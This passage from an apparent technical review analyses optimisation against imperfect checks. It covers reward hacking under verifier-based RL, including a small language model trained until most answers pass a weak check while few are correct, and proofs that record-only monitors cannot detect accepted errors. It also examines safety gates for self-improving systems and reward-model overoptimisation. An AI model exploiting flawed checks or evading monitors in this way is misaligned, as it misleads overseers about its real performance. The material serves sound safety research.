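Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose that rejected answers are short, correct answers are longer and accepted errors are longest. A policy that learns to write longer answers moves first from rejected answers to correct ones, then to accepted errors. If correct answers were the longest, learning to write longer answers would favour them over accepted errors. Leakage would then be negative and could outweigh the hack bias.

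The simplest case has one answer in each group and a separate adjustable score for each answer. Leakage is then $-1$ and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are already errors. If the initial shares are 20% correct answers, 40% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, correctness rises at first because the other two groups both gain share from the rejected answers. But the accepted errors' lead over correct answers keeps growing, and correctness falls as acceptance approaches 100%. Moya and colleagues do not claim that neural networks in general follow this pattern.

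A test of the formula used a small artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, where every gradient can be computed exactly. The check initially accepted two thirds of the answers. When 10% of the accepted answers were errors, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

In another test they kept the initial hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which earn no reward. This changed the initial leakage. Correctness rose briefly and then began to fall when the initial leakage was $+1$, but rose over the whole plotted range when it was $-3$. The initial hacked share is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

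The same process can run almost to completion in a language model. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The check was a simple program that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint always passed. After 20 rounds of training with GRPO, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. Exploitation was unusually easy in this experiment because earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model a mixture of answers, 30% of which were wrong but passed the check. The experiment does not estimate how often training goes this way.

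### What the training record cannot reveal

Close monitoring of training may not reveal the shift. Moya and colleagues prove that three kinds of guarantee are impossible for an observer who has no information about correctness beyond the check's verdicts, even with a complete training record that includes every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter value and gradient.

The argument uses assignments of correctness, meaning rules that label every possible answer as correct or incorrect. For a prompt with three possible answers, these are three of the assignments that fit the check's verdicts:

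| Answer | Verdict of the check | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| B | Accept | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| C | Reject | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Two training runs, one in a world where Assignment 1 is true and the other in a world where Assignment 2 is true, start from the same parameters and use the same random choices. They draw the same prompt and sample the same answer, and the check returns the same verdict. Because the training procedure never uses the answer's actual correctness, both runs then make the same update. The next step therefore also starts from identical parameters, and by induction the two records stay identical throughout training.

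Proposition 4.1 concerns the detection of accepted errors, which occur under Assignment 2 but not under Assignment 1. An alarm that depends only on the record must go off equally often under both assignments, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Proposition 4.2 concerns identifying which accepted answers are errors. Suppose the observer knows that some are, which rules out Assignment 1. Assignments 2 and 3 remain, and they give opposite labels to A and B. Any guess about A is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so the probability of error is at least one half under at least one of them.

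Proposition 4.3 states that a rule based only on the record cannot guarantee to reduce accepted errors while preserving correct answers, even if it does not have to identify the errors. Under Assignment 2, the rule must make B less likely without making A less likely. Under Assignment 3, it must make A less likely without making B less likely. Because the record is the same under both assignments, the rule makes the same update in each, and no single update can meet both requirements.

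This last limit applies to the usual KL penalty, which depends on the policy and the reference but not on correctness. The penalty does restrict how much the probability of accepted errors can change. If training starts at the reference policy with acceptance rate $p_0$, the bound under exact gradient flow is

$$|p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}} ,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $p_0 = 0.5$, guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points takes a weight of 25, when the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. The same bound applies to correct answers, so a penalty this strong would also prevent most of the learning.

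The proofs assume that the check stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct answer and that nobody has prior knowledge of which answers are correct. The assumption about rejections matters little here, because allowing wrongful rejections only adds to the assignments that fit the record. The assumption that the check stays fixed matters more, because a test that engineers add after seeing a suspicious answer brings in information about correctness.

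The third assumption is the most likely to fail in practice. It allows every labelling of the accepted answers, including one in which a program that prints memorised outputs is correct and a proper solution is wrong. A programmer who read the code would immediately reject that labelling, so Moya and colleagues say their results do not mean that every monitor fails on every task. A working monitor needs knowledge of the task that the check did not supply. Audits provide some of it, because each audit rules out every labelling that disagrees with its result, and Moya and colleagues use audits to build a correction to training.

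### How false acceptances accumulate

Gating can fail even if nothing learns from the gate's verdicts. Suppose a gate admits 2% of unsafe proposals and the proposals are independent. The chance that it has admitted none of the first $n$ unsafe proposals is $0.98^n$, which first drops below one half at $n = 35$. After 200 unsafe proposals, the chance is about 1.8%, and the gate has admitted four of them on average.

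How soon this happens depends on how common unsafe proposals are. If 5% of proposals are unsafe, it takes about 4,000 to reach 200 unsafe ones. In a simulated robot controller that Scrivens studied, about 81% of random changes were unsafe, so fewer than 250 proposals would be enough.

A more accurate gate delays the problem in proportion to the reduction in its false acceptance rate. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance of a clean record falls to 1.8% after 2,000 unsafe proposals instead of 200. To keep a reasonable chance of a clean record forever, the rate has to fall fast enough that its sum over all unsafe proposals is finite. If the rate at the $n$-th unsafe proposal is $0.02/n^2$, the sum is about 0.033, and the chance of never admitting an unsafe proposal is about 97%. If the rate is $0.02/n$, the sum grows without limit and the gate will eventually admit one.

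These figures assume that the proposals do not adapt to the gate. A system that learns which proposals pass will tend to raise the 2%, for the same reasons that training can raise the hacked share. The figures also assume that a single accepted error is a failure, which makes sense if the error is irreversible. If a later exact check can find and undo the error, it is more useful to measure how many errors get through and how long each remains in place.

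### The price of an ever stricter gate

A stricter threshold, like a wider margin, also costs safe proposals. Scrivens asks whether a gate can keep its total of false acceptances finite and still accept useful changes without limit. With $\delta_n$ for the false acceptance rate at step $n$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ for the true positive rate, the two conditions are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty .$$

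The main theorem is that no classifier can meet both requirements if $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p > 1$ and the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals overlap enough.

The proof starts from a bound on a single step. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of the classifier's input features for safe and unsafe proposals, and let $A$ be the set of features that it accepts. Then

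$$\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A \frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\, dP^- \;\le\; \left(\int \Big(\frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\Big)^{\alpha} dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} P^-(A)^{\,1-1/\alpha} = C_\alpha\, \delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \tfrac{1}{\alpha} ,$$

by Hölder's inequality, for any $\alpha > 1$ that makes the integral finite. The constant $C_\alpha$ depends only on the two distributions. Making $\delta$ small therefore forces the true positive rate down as well.

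To see how expensive this gets, suppose the gate's score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and that safe proposals average one point more than unsafe ones. The best possible gate then performs as follows:

| Share of unsafe proposals accepted | Share of safe proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| 2% | 14.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

When $\alpha = 3$, the bound is $\mathrm{TPR} \le 2.72\,\delta^{2/3}$. Under the schedule $\delta_n = 0.02/n^2$, the true positive rates sum to at most 0.72. If one safe proposal arrived at each step, the gate would accept fewer than one of them on average, however long it ran.

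For a finite run of $N$ steps in which the false acceptance rates may add up to $B$, Scrivens derives the most that the true positive rates can add up to:

$$U^*(N,B) = N \cdot \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{best}}(B/N) .$$

With a million steps, $B = 1$ and the same normal distributions, the ceiling is about 87. A gate that accepted half of the safe proposals and no unsafe ones would reach 500,000.

### How far the theorem reaches

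The result depends on the schedule. The rates $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ have a finite sum but fall more slowly than any schedule the theorem covers, and Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may meet both conditions in this case. The experimental paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, goes further than the theorem by claiming in its introduction that no classifier can meet both conditions when the distributions overlap.

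The finite ceiling does not have this gap, but it depends heavily on how well the gate separates safe proposals from unsafe ones. The ceiling of 87 for a million steps assumes a separation of one standard deviation. The gate in the earlier example of 10,000 candidates accepted 95% of safe items and 2% of unsafe ones, which implies a separation of about 3.7 in the same normal model and raises the ceiling to about 146,000. A good classifier could therefore keep accepting useful changes for a long time within a small error budget.

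The assumption about overlap is more troublesome, because the alternative that Scrivens proposes conflicts with it. This alternative, the ball verifier, starts from parameters $\theta_0$ that an exact evaluation has shown to be safe with a margin $m$. For a robot, $m$ is its closest approach to any obstacle in a fixed set of test scenarios. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts new parameters $\theta$ only if

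$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < r = \frac{m}{L} .$$

The path then shifts by less than $m$, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in those scenarios. The gate never accepts an unsafe change, and it only has to compute a distance.

But the ball verifier is also a rule that accepts some parameters and rejects others. The theorem assumes that any region with zero probability under the unsafe distribution also has zero probability under the safe one. The ball contains some safe parameters and no unsafe ones, so if a classifier sees the parameters themselves, the ball contradicts this assumption and the theorem does not apply. The theorem can apply only to classifiers whose features do not distinguish points inside the ball from unsafe points outside it. A classifier given the distance from $\theta_0$ as a feature could draw the same boundary as the ball verifier. The verifier's advantage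 comes from the exact evaluation at $\theta_0$ and the bound on $L$, which together locate a safe region.

### The experiments, and the size of the steps

Scrivens tested 18 classifier gates on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 failed the two conditions. One of them, a deep network given all 240 parameters as input, classified its training data perfectly, but in use its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true positive rates to only 66. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42.

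These failures are weaker evidence than they appear. No finite run can show whether an infinite sum converges. The classifiers mostly kept a roughly constant false acceptance rate, and any constant rate above zero automatically fails the first condition. In a further test with artificial data and a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe proposals and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it counted as a failure for this reason alone. The classifiers also had little information for telling safe changes from unsafe ones. In three other simulated control tasks, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091, so the two kinds of change looked almost identical to the gates.

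The ball verifier, by contrast, accepted 500 out of 500 changes to the robot controller, and all of them were safe. But these random changes were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per parameter instead of 0.01. A gate that accepted everything would have had the same record on them.

Scrivens does report a comparison at matched step size, in which the ball verifier accepted no changes, safe or unsafe. A typical change of the larger size is about twenty times the ball's radius. In the same comparison, a gate modelled on constrained policy optimisation, a safe reinforcement learning method, had false acceptance rates that added up to 17 and true positive rates that added up to 49. The comparison is therefore between a gate that makes some errors and one that allows no progress. Counting acceptances also hides the difference in step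 size, because small and large accepted changes count equally.

### Moving the ball

A system that stays inside one ball can soon improve no further, so Scrivens moves the ball. When the system has improved as far as the radius allows, an exact evaluation confirms that the new parameters are safe and measures their margin, and a new ball starts there. The gate takes little compute between these exact evaluations but still depends on them, and in effect it determines when to run one.

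How far this goes depends on whether improvement leads towards the limit or away from it. With a simulated robot arm and no obstacles, the margin nearly doubled over ten balls and the radius grew from 0.074 to 0.780. After Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, the radius fell to 0.005 and improvement stalled. This is usual when breaking the limit is rewarded, because the optimiser uses up the margin that the gate needs.

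One of the five runs with obstacles also produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. The guarantee of zero false acceptances holds only if $L$ is a true upper bound, and these runs used estimates. Provable bounds on $L$ exist for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but they give a much smaller radius. For the controller with 240 parameters, the radius was 0.0021 with the provable bound and 0.0262 with the estimate.

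The constants are again estimates at language-model scale. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, by training about 1.3 million added parameters. The ball verifier accepted 158 of 200 steps, and the other 42 went to an exact check consisting of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, the exact check rejected 20 of the 49 updates that reached it. The final model scored 0.98 and counted as unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with a gate that admits no unsafe change.

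The safety measure was probably the fraction of prompts passed, since the score was 0.98 on 50 prompts. Such a score jumps when a single answer changes from safe to unsafe, even if the parameters barely change. No finite Lipschitz constant can bound a jump, so better estimates of $L$ would not fix the problem. The method would need a safety measure that changes smoothly with the parameters.

Both papers are preprints by one independent researcher, and there seems to be no published reply or replication. The bound on a single step is a standard inequality, as Scrivens says, and there is no reason to doubt it. The conclusion that safety gates should rely on verification instead of classification needs much more support than these experiments give.

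### Evidence instead of proof

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) proposes a gate that runs a fresh statistical test on each proposed change instead of using a classifier or a proof. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The statistical version gives each test a share of a finite error budget. If the tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement stays below a level the user chooses. The guarantee covers only the objective the tests measure.

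Collecting more evidence per proposal gets around the trade-off by increasing the separation between safe and unsafe changes. Suppose one noisy exact evaluation separates them by one standard deviation. The average of $k$ independent evaluations separates them by $\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations, so about 23 evaluations are enough to accept half of the safe changes and only one unsafe change in a million. Running the same learned check 23 times would not help, because it would repeat its errors.

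*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that any fixed gate that accepts a change only when it can check a proof of improvement misses infinitely many improvements. Such a gate may still accept infinitely many others, so the result does not rule out continued progress. In practice, most evaluations are bounded tests of a proxy, and applying them more strictly does not remove the gap between the proxy and the intended objective.

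## Experiments in engineering design

Engineering is a good field for measuring how often an optimiser returns designs that a learned check wrongly passes, because the exact check is often a simulator. The simulator may be too slow to run at every step of a search, but researchers can run it afterwards on a few hundred returned designs. It gives the same result each time for a given design, so researchers can agree on whether the design failed.

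An older experiment in drug design had no exact check. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Philipp Renz and colleagues (2019) had software search for molecules that a classifier scored as likely to act on a biological target. They held back a control classifier trained for the same task on different data. The search raised the first classifier's scores more than the control's, so the software had partly exploited quirks of the first classifier. Because the control was also a learned model, the experiment could show that the two classifiers' scores diverged but not how many of the molecules would have failed in a laboratory.

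### A margin that works on random designs

Thind and colleagues used three simulated systems. The first is a reactor that turns methane into benzene. The optimiser chooses two gas flows, a temperature and the tube's length and diameter, and benzene output must meet a required minimum. The second is the Williams–Otto plant, a standard test problem that requires a minimum product flow. The third is the Hanoi water network described earlier, which has 31 junctions and 34 pipes in eight groups.

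They first measured what an ordinary conformal margin does for returned designs. Each system had five runs with 200 objectives per run, and the simulator checked every result. The margin covered 89% to 94% of random designs, close to the intended 90%, but it hardly changed the share of returned designs that broke the limit:

| System | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|
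| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In six of the 15 runs, the margin slightly increased the number of violations. The margin was negative in two of those six. Thind and colleagues had fitted the surrogates to err on the strict side, so the surrogates in these two runs already covered more than 90% of random designs, and calibration loosened them.

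The violation rates are high partly because of the choice of objectives. Thind and colleagues drew the objectives in equal numbers from five families, and in two of these they set the weights to draw the solver towards a design where the surrogate is unusually lenient. An engineer whose prices and demands are unrelated to the surrogate's errors might see far fewer violations.

A second experiment, on the reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, avoided this problem by using random weights. It compared the margin's coverage on random designs, on designs the optimiser returned, and on random designs as close to the edge of the accepted region as the returned ones. The last group tested whether the margin was simply weak near the edge. Over 30 runs, the margin covered 89.5% to 99.0% of the random designs. Its coverage of the returned designs was below 90% in 26 runs and fell to 17% in the worst.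 In almost every run, coverage of the returned designs was also lower than coverage of the matched designs near the edge, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so the optimiser's choice of designs caused most of the loss.

Thind and colleagues also added a penalty that pulled the solver towards a safe design in the interior. Coverage of the returned designs rose as they strengthened the penalty, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

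An uncovered design can still meet the limit if its prediction plus margin is far enough inside it, so a coverage of 17% does not mean that 83% of the designs broke the limit. In most of the set-ups, the prediction plus margin varied by 5 or 6 units across the returned designs, so for some designs it was well inside the limit. The first experiment is better evidence of harm because it counted violations directly, although its objectives were more adversarial.

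Asking for more coverage helped, but it worsened the objective values. With a 99% margin on the reactor, a surrogate in the form of an algebraic expression covered all its returned designs, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with a 90% margin. With a neural network, coverage was still 3 to 23 percentage points below 99%.

### Calibrating on the designs the optimiser returns

Thind and colleagues' remedy, selected-risk calibration, starts from a family of margins that can vary from design to design:

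$$m(x) = \eta\left[(1-\theta) + \theta\,\frac{\hat\sigma(x)}{\bar\sigma}\right].$$

Here $\hat\sigma(x)$ is a second model's estimate of the surrogate's error at $x$, and $\bar\sigma$ is its median. The size $\eta$ sets the overall level. The shape $\theta$ runs from 0, which gives a constant margin, to 1, which makes the margin proportional to the estimated error. The procedure then has five steps, each of which uses newly drawn objectives where it needs any:

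1. Choose a few shapes and a target cost, meaning how much objective value the returned designs may give up on average.
2. Solve 100 objectives with each shape and adjust its size until it meets the target cost. This step does not need the simulator.
3. Solve 300 new objectives with each shape, simulate the returned designs, and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
4. Fix that margin, solve another 300 objectives with it, and count the violations. A run in which the solver finds no design counts as one.
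5. Certify the margin if an upper confidence limit on its selected risk is below the target.

The confidence limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $N$ violations among $n$ objectives, it is the highest violation rate at which a count that low would still have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$:

$$U = \sup\{\,r : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,r) \le N) \ge \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Thind and colleagues tested 40 margins, aiming for a selected risk of at most 12%. To keep the chance of certifying any margin above that risk to at most 5%, they set $\varepsilon = 0.05/40$ for each test. A margin then passes with up to 19 violations in 300, an observed rate of 6.3%. A margin tested alone at the 5% level could have had 26. The theorem guarantees this 5% limit whatever the surrogate's quality, because the test uses only the final designs.

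Of the 40 margins, 28 passed certification. Thind and colleagues tested 30 of them, both certified and rejected, on 200 more objectives each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. When they repeated the certification of all 40 on new objectives, 39 verdicts stayed the same. The exception had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second. In one of the eight reactor runs, no margin passed at any of the three cost levels, so the method returned nothing.

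The best shape for the margin differed between the systems. On the reactor, the procedure chose a constant margin in 22 of 24 cases, though it breaks ties in favour of a constant margin. On the Williams–Otto plant, it always chose a margin that varied with the estimated error.

The certificate applies only to objectives like the sampled ones. If future objectives follow a different distribution, the selected risk can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. For example, if 5% of future objectives are of a kind missing from the sample, the risk may be up to five percentage points higher. The 12% is an average over the five families, and the figure for one family could be much worse. A different solver, or the same solver with fewer starting points, needs a new certificate.

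The method needs many simulator runs. For each cost level, choosing among five shapes took 1,500 runs and certification took 300. By comparison, the surrogates in the next experiment were trained on 1,000 designs. The method therefore suits a surrogate that engineers will reuse for many objectives.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Any method can reduce violations by being more cautious, so a fair comparison holds the cost fixed. Thind and colleagues tested a more flexible correction, a function fitted to the surrogate's errors at 100 returned designs and 2,000 designs near the edge of the accepted region, along with ordinary held-out data. They adjusted each rival method until it gave up about the same objective value, or compared it with a correction that cost less. At the highest of three cost levels, the average violation rates were as follows, with some averages covering fewer than five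 runs:

| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Conformal constraint learning, as published | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| The same, with the extra 2,100 designs | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble of five surrogates | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Locally weighted conformal margin | 38% | 21% | 8% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |

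Across all systems and cost levels, the correction had no more violations than the rival method in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. These comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same corrections and objectives. The third row of the table separates the effect of the method from the effect of its data. On the reactor, the extra designs alone reduced violations from 33% to 12%, so most of the improvement came from knowing which designs to check. On the water network, the extra designs made almost no difference.

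The correction did less well where the surrogate was already accurate. The Hanoi surrogate explained over 99% of the variance in its training data, compared with 76% to 90% for the other two. Simpler methods matched or beat the correction on Hanoi at some cost levels.

These figures exclude the certification step, which accepts or rejects a margin but does not change the designs that margin returns. At the lowest cost level, the correction still let through violations for 42% of objectives on the reactor and 35% on the water network. Certification would reject margins like these, so although the correction did better than the other methods in 57 of 62 comparisons, that does not show it is safe.

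### A conflicting result on the same reactor

Ovalle and colleagues, who developed conformal constraint learning, report much better results for it. They solved 100 reactor problems with random cost weights, using four types of surrogate. With each type, at least 90% of the returned designs met the true limit, as their theorem guarantees. With neural networks, however, the objective values were about 7% worse on average than those of competing methods. An ensemble method reached roughly 90% only when it used neural networks, and it took around a hundred times longer to solve.

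The figure of 33% violations from Thind and colleagues is for the same method on the same reactor, at the method's published setting. The surrogates and objectives differ, and the hostile objectives probably explain part of the gap. The experiment with random weights is a closer match because it drew the weights as Ovalle and colleagues did and included the same kind of margin and a neural network of the same size. Coverage of the returned designs was poor there too, but Ovalle and colleagues counted violations, not coverage. An uncovered design can still be acceptable, so both sets of measurements can be right.

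The disagreement is about what the 90% success rate proves. Ovalle and colleagues' theorem depends on the independence assumption discussed earlier. They tested the assumption on 1,000 random designs, where the neural network's margins covered 95.4% of the feasible designs and 89.3% of the infeasible ones. These figures confirm coverage on random designs, which nobody disputes, but the assumption concerns the designs that the check accepts. They acknowledge that it could fail if the check tends to accept designs where coverage is poor, and they regard some assumption of this kind as unavoidable. Their reactor results are good evidence for the objectives they used, but an engineer with other objectives would have to measure the selected risk again.

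Ovalle and colleagues' second test, in which they design cheap food baskets that people will find palatable, is weaker evidence because its "exact" check was also a learned model. No simulator of palatability exists, so they trained a neural network on 5,000 rated baskets and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained the learned checks on half of the same baskets, so the "exact" check may share some of those checks' errors.

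### Keeping the search near the data

Trust regions are an alternative to margins. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the need for them with a neural network that predicts wine scores. Real wines with higher acidity have a lower pH, but the optimiser chose a wine with high acidity and a high pH. The network had no data on such wines, so its prediction for this one was unreliable.

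The simplest trust region is a box around the training data. A tighter one is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training points. Both can include large areas with no training data. Shi and colleagues instead use an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data at random thresholds. Separating an unusual point from the rest takes fewer splits than separating one in a dense region. The solver may choose only points that take more than a set number of splits in every tree. Standard solvers can handle this rule with yes-or-no variables.

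The experiments used seven mathematical functions with known minimums. The learned model was the objective rather than a safety check, so the tests measured how much worse solutions were than the model predicted. Over 210 problems, the isolation forest closed 73.0% of the gap between the unrestricted solution's true value and the real minimum, and reduced the prediction error by 81.6%. The convex hull closed 43.9% of the gap and reduced the error by 49.9%. The unrestricted solution was better than the isolation forest's in only 15 problems.

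Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from these figures. First, the training data were centred on the true minimum, so a rule that pulls the search towards the data also pulls it towards the answer. Shi and colleagues repeated the tests after removing the data closest to the minimum, and the isolation forest still performed best in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model, but the remaining data still surrounded the minimum. Second, a trust region cannot make up for a poor model. When the model was a linear regression, which explained almost none of the variation in these functions, taking the best point in the training data beat the isolation forest on six of the seven functions.

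Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, extend the convex hull of the training data to include outcomes. They add the observed constraint and objective values to each training point. The solver's choice, together with the model's prediction for it, must then be a weighted average of these extended points. This rules out many overly optimistic predictions.

Their smallest example minimises $(x-1.75)^2$ from four observations, at $x = 1$, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The learned model is the best-fit straight line, $0.5x - 0.406$. The ordinary hull allows any $x$ from 1 to 3, so the solver picks $x = 1$, where the line predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56. The extended hull excludes this point because no mixture of the observations gives a value as low as 0.09 at $x = 1$. The solver then picks $x$ at about 1.37, where the prediction is 0.28 and the true value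 is 0.14. The prediction error falls by more than two thirds.

In 37,800 experiments on the same seven functions, the extended hull had a smaller prediction error than the ordinary hull more than 60% of the time. Zhu and Burer also tried it on learned constraints. In a small pricing problem with a cap on total demand, the typical violation of the cap with the extended hull was 11% of the violation with a simple box, compared with 99% for the ordinary hull. The extended hull reduced violations by making the solutions more conservative. Its error in the optimal revenue was almost eleven times as large as the box's, and its chosen prices were about 17 times as far from the best ones.

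Another example concerns avocado prices in the United States. Predicted profit fell from $45.8 million without a trust region to $38.0 million with the hull and $32.5 million with the extended hull. The lowest figure comes from prices closest to past sales and may well be the most realistic, but there is no exact check to verify it.

Trust regions give no guarantee, because a prediction can be wrong even near the data. In the unit-square example from the theory of selection, the data fill the whole square, so their convex hull contains almost all of it and the optimiser can still get close to the bad corner. The extended hull would solve this problem because the true constraint is linear. Noise-free observations then lie on a plane, and the extended hull allows only designs where the surrogate is exactly right. With a curved constraint, the observations no longer lie on a plane, and the solver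 can exploit the surrogate's errors again.

Thind and colleagues tested the ordinary hull on their two chemical plants and found violations for 4.5% to 31.5% of objectives. Even the hull setting that gave up the least objective value gave up more than the largest loss in their main comparison. Their own correction had fewer violations than the hull at 24 of the hull's 30 settings, while giving up no more objective value.

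### When the errors are on the strict side

A learned check can also fail by rejecting usable designs. Suppose two surrogates never underestimate the constraint value, so neither accepts an unacceptable design. Both are tested on 100 usable designs, half of which lie 0.5 units inside the limit and half 3 units inside. The first surrogate overestimates the constraint value by 1 for the designs near the limit and has no error on the rest. The second overestimates it by 1 for the designs far inside and has no error on those near the limit. Their average error is the same, but the first surrogate rejects half of the designs and the second rejects none. The average error does not show how many usable designs a surrogate rejects, because an error far from the limit counts as much as one that changes the verdict.

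## Experiments in language-model training

Engineers can run a simulator on every design their optimiser returns, but language-model researchers usually have to rely on human judgement, and tracking exploitation through a whole training run would take many thousands of human judgements. They avoid this by using a larger model in place of people or by choosing tasks with known right answers. These experiments give the clearest measurements, but most concern general quality or correctness. Experiments on safety checks are fewer, and their standard of truth is less certain.

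### A larger model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against each one. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track the true reward at every stage of optimisation.

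They used two kinds of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the weights alone, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

This is about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

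$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) .$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In the best-of-$n$ curve, $\alpha$ sets the initial rise and $\beta$ the later fall. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls more gently. The learned reward keeps rising after the gold score has peaked.

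Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results well up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly enough with reward-model size to be predictable. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

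Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same effect, so a divergence budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A KL penalty had no benefit beyond that of early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

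The fall in the gold score also rules out the simplest theory, in which the check's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, as in the first examples in the theory of selection. Under that theory, a higher learned reward would always mean a higher expected gold score. So either the errors have a different distribution, or they depend on the kind of answer.

### How much optimisation the data can support

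Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of answers. A policy then uses the results to choose a relevant answer, while staying within an average divergence $K$ of a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over the starting policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

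$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the divergence limit, a standard inequality for relative entropy states that, for any $t > 0$,

$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] ,$$

where $R$ is the true reward of the answer chosen by the starting policy $\pi_0$. That policy chooses without regard to reward, so $R$ is normally distributed and the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

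The data limit follows from the number of answers compared. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers and give the policy no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared answer gains nothing on average. The policy can at most pick the best compared answer that is relevant to the prompt. At most about $2pM$ compared answers are relevant, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

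Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. If the annotators compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, they can rank the whole set. The policy then draws about $e^K$ relevant answers from the set at random and picks the highest-ranked one. For large $K$ and $M$, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound.

The recommended divergence budget grows like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, while a larger one adds risk without increasing the possible gain. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real system, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the initial one. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most 0.69 nats of extra divergence, so in best-of-$n$ sampling the number of candidates should grow no faster than the number of comparisons. The data limit also rises slowly with more comparisons. With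 $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

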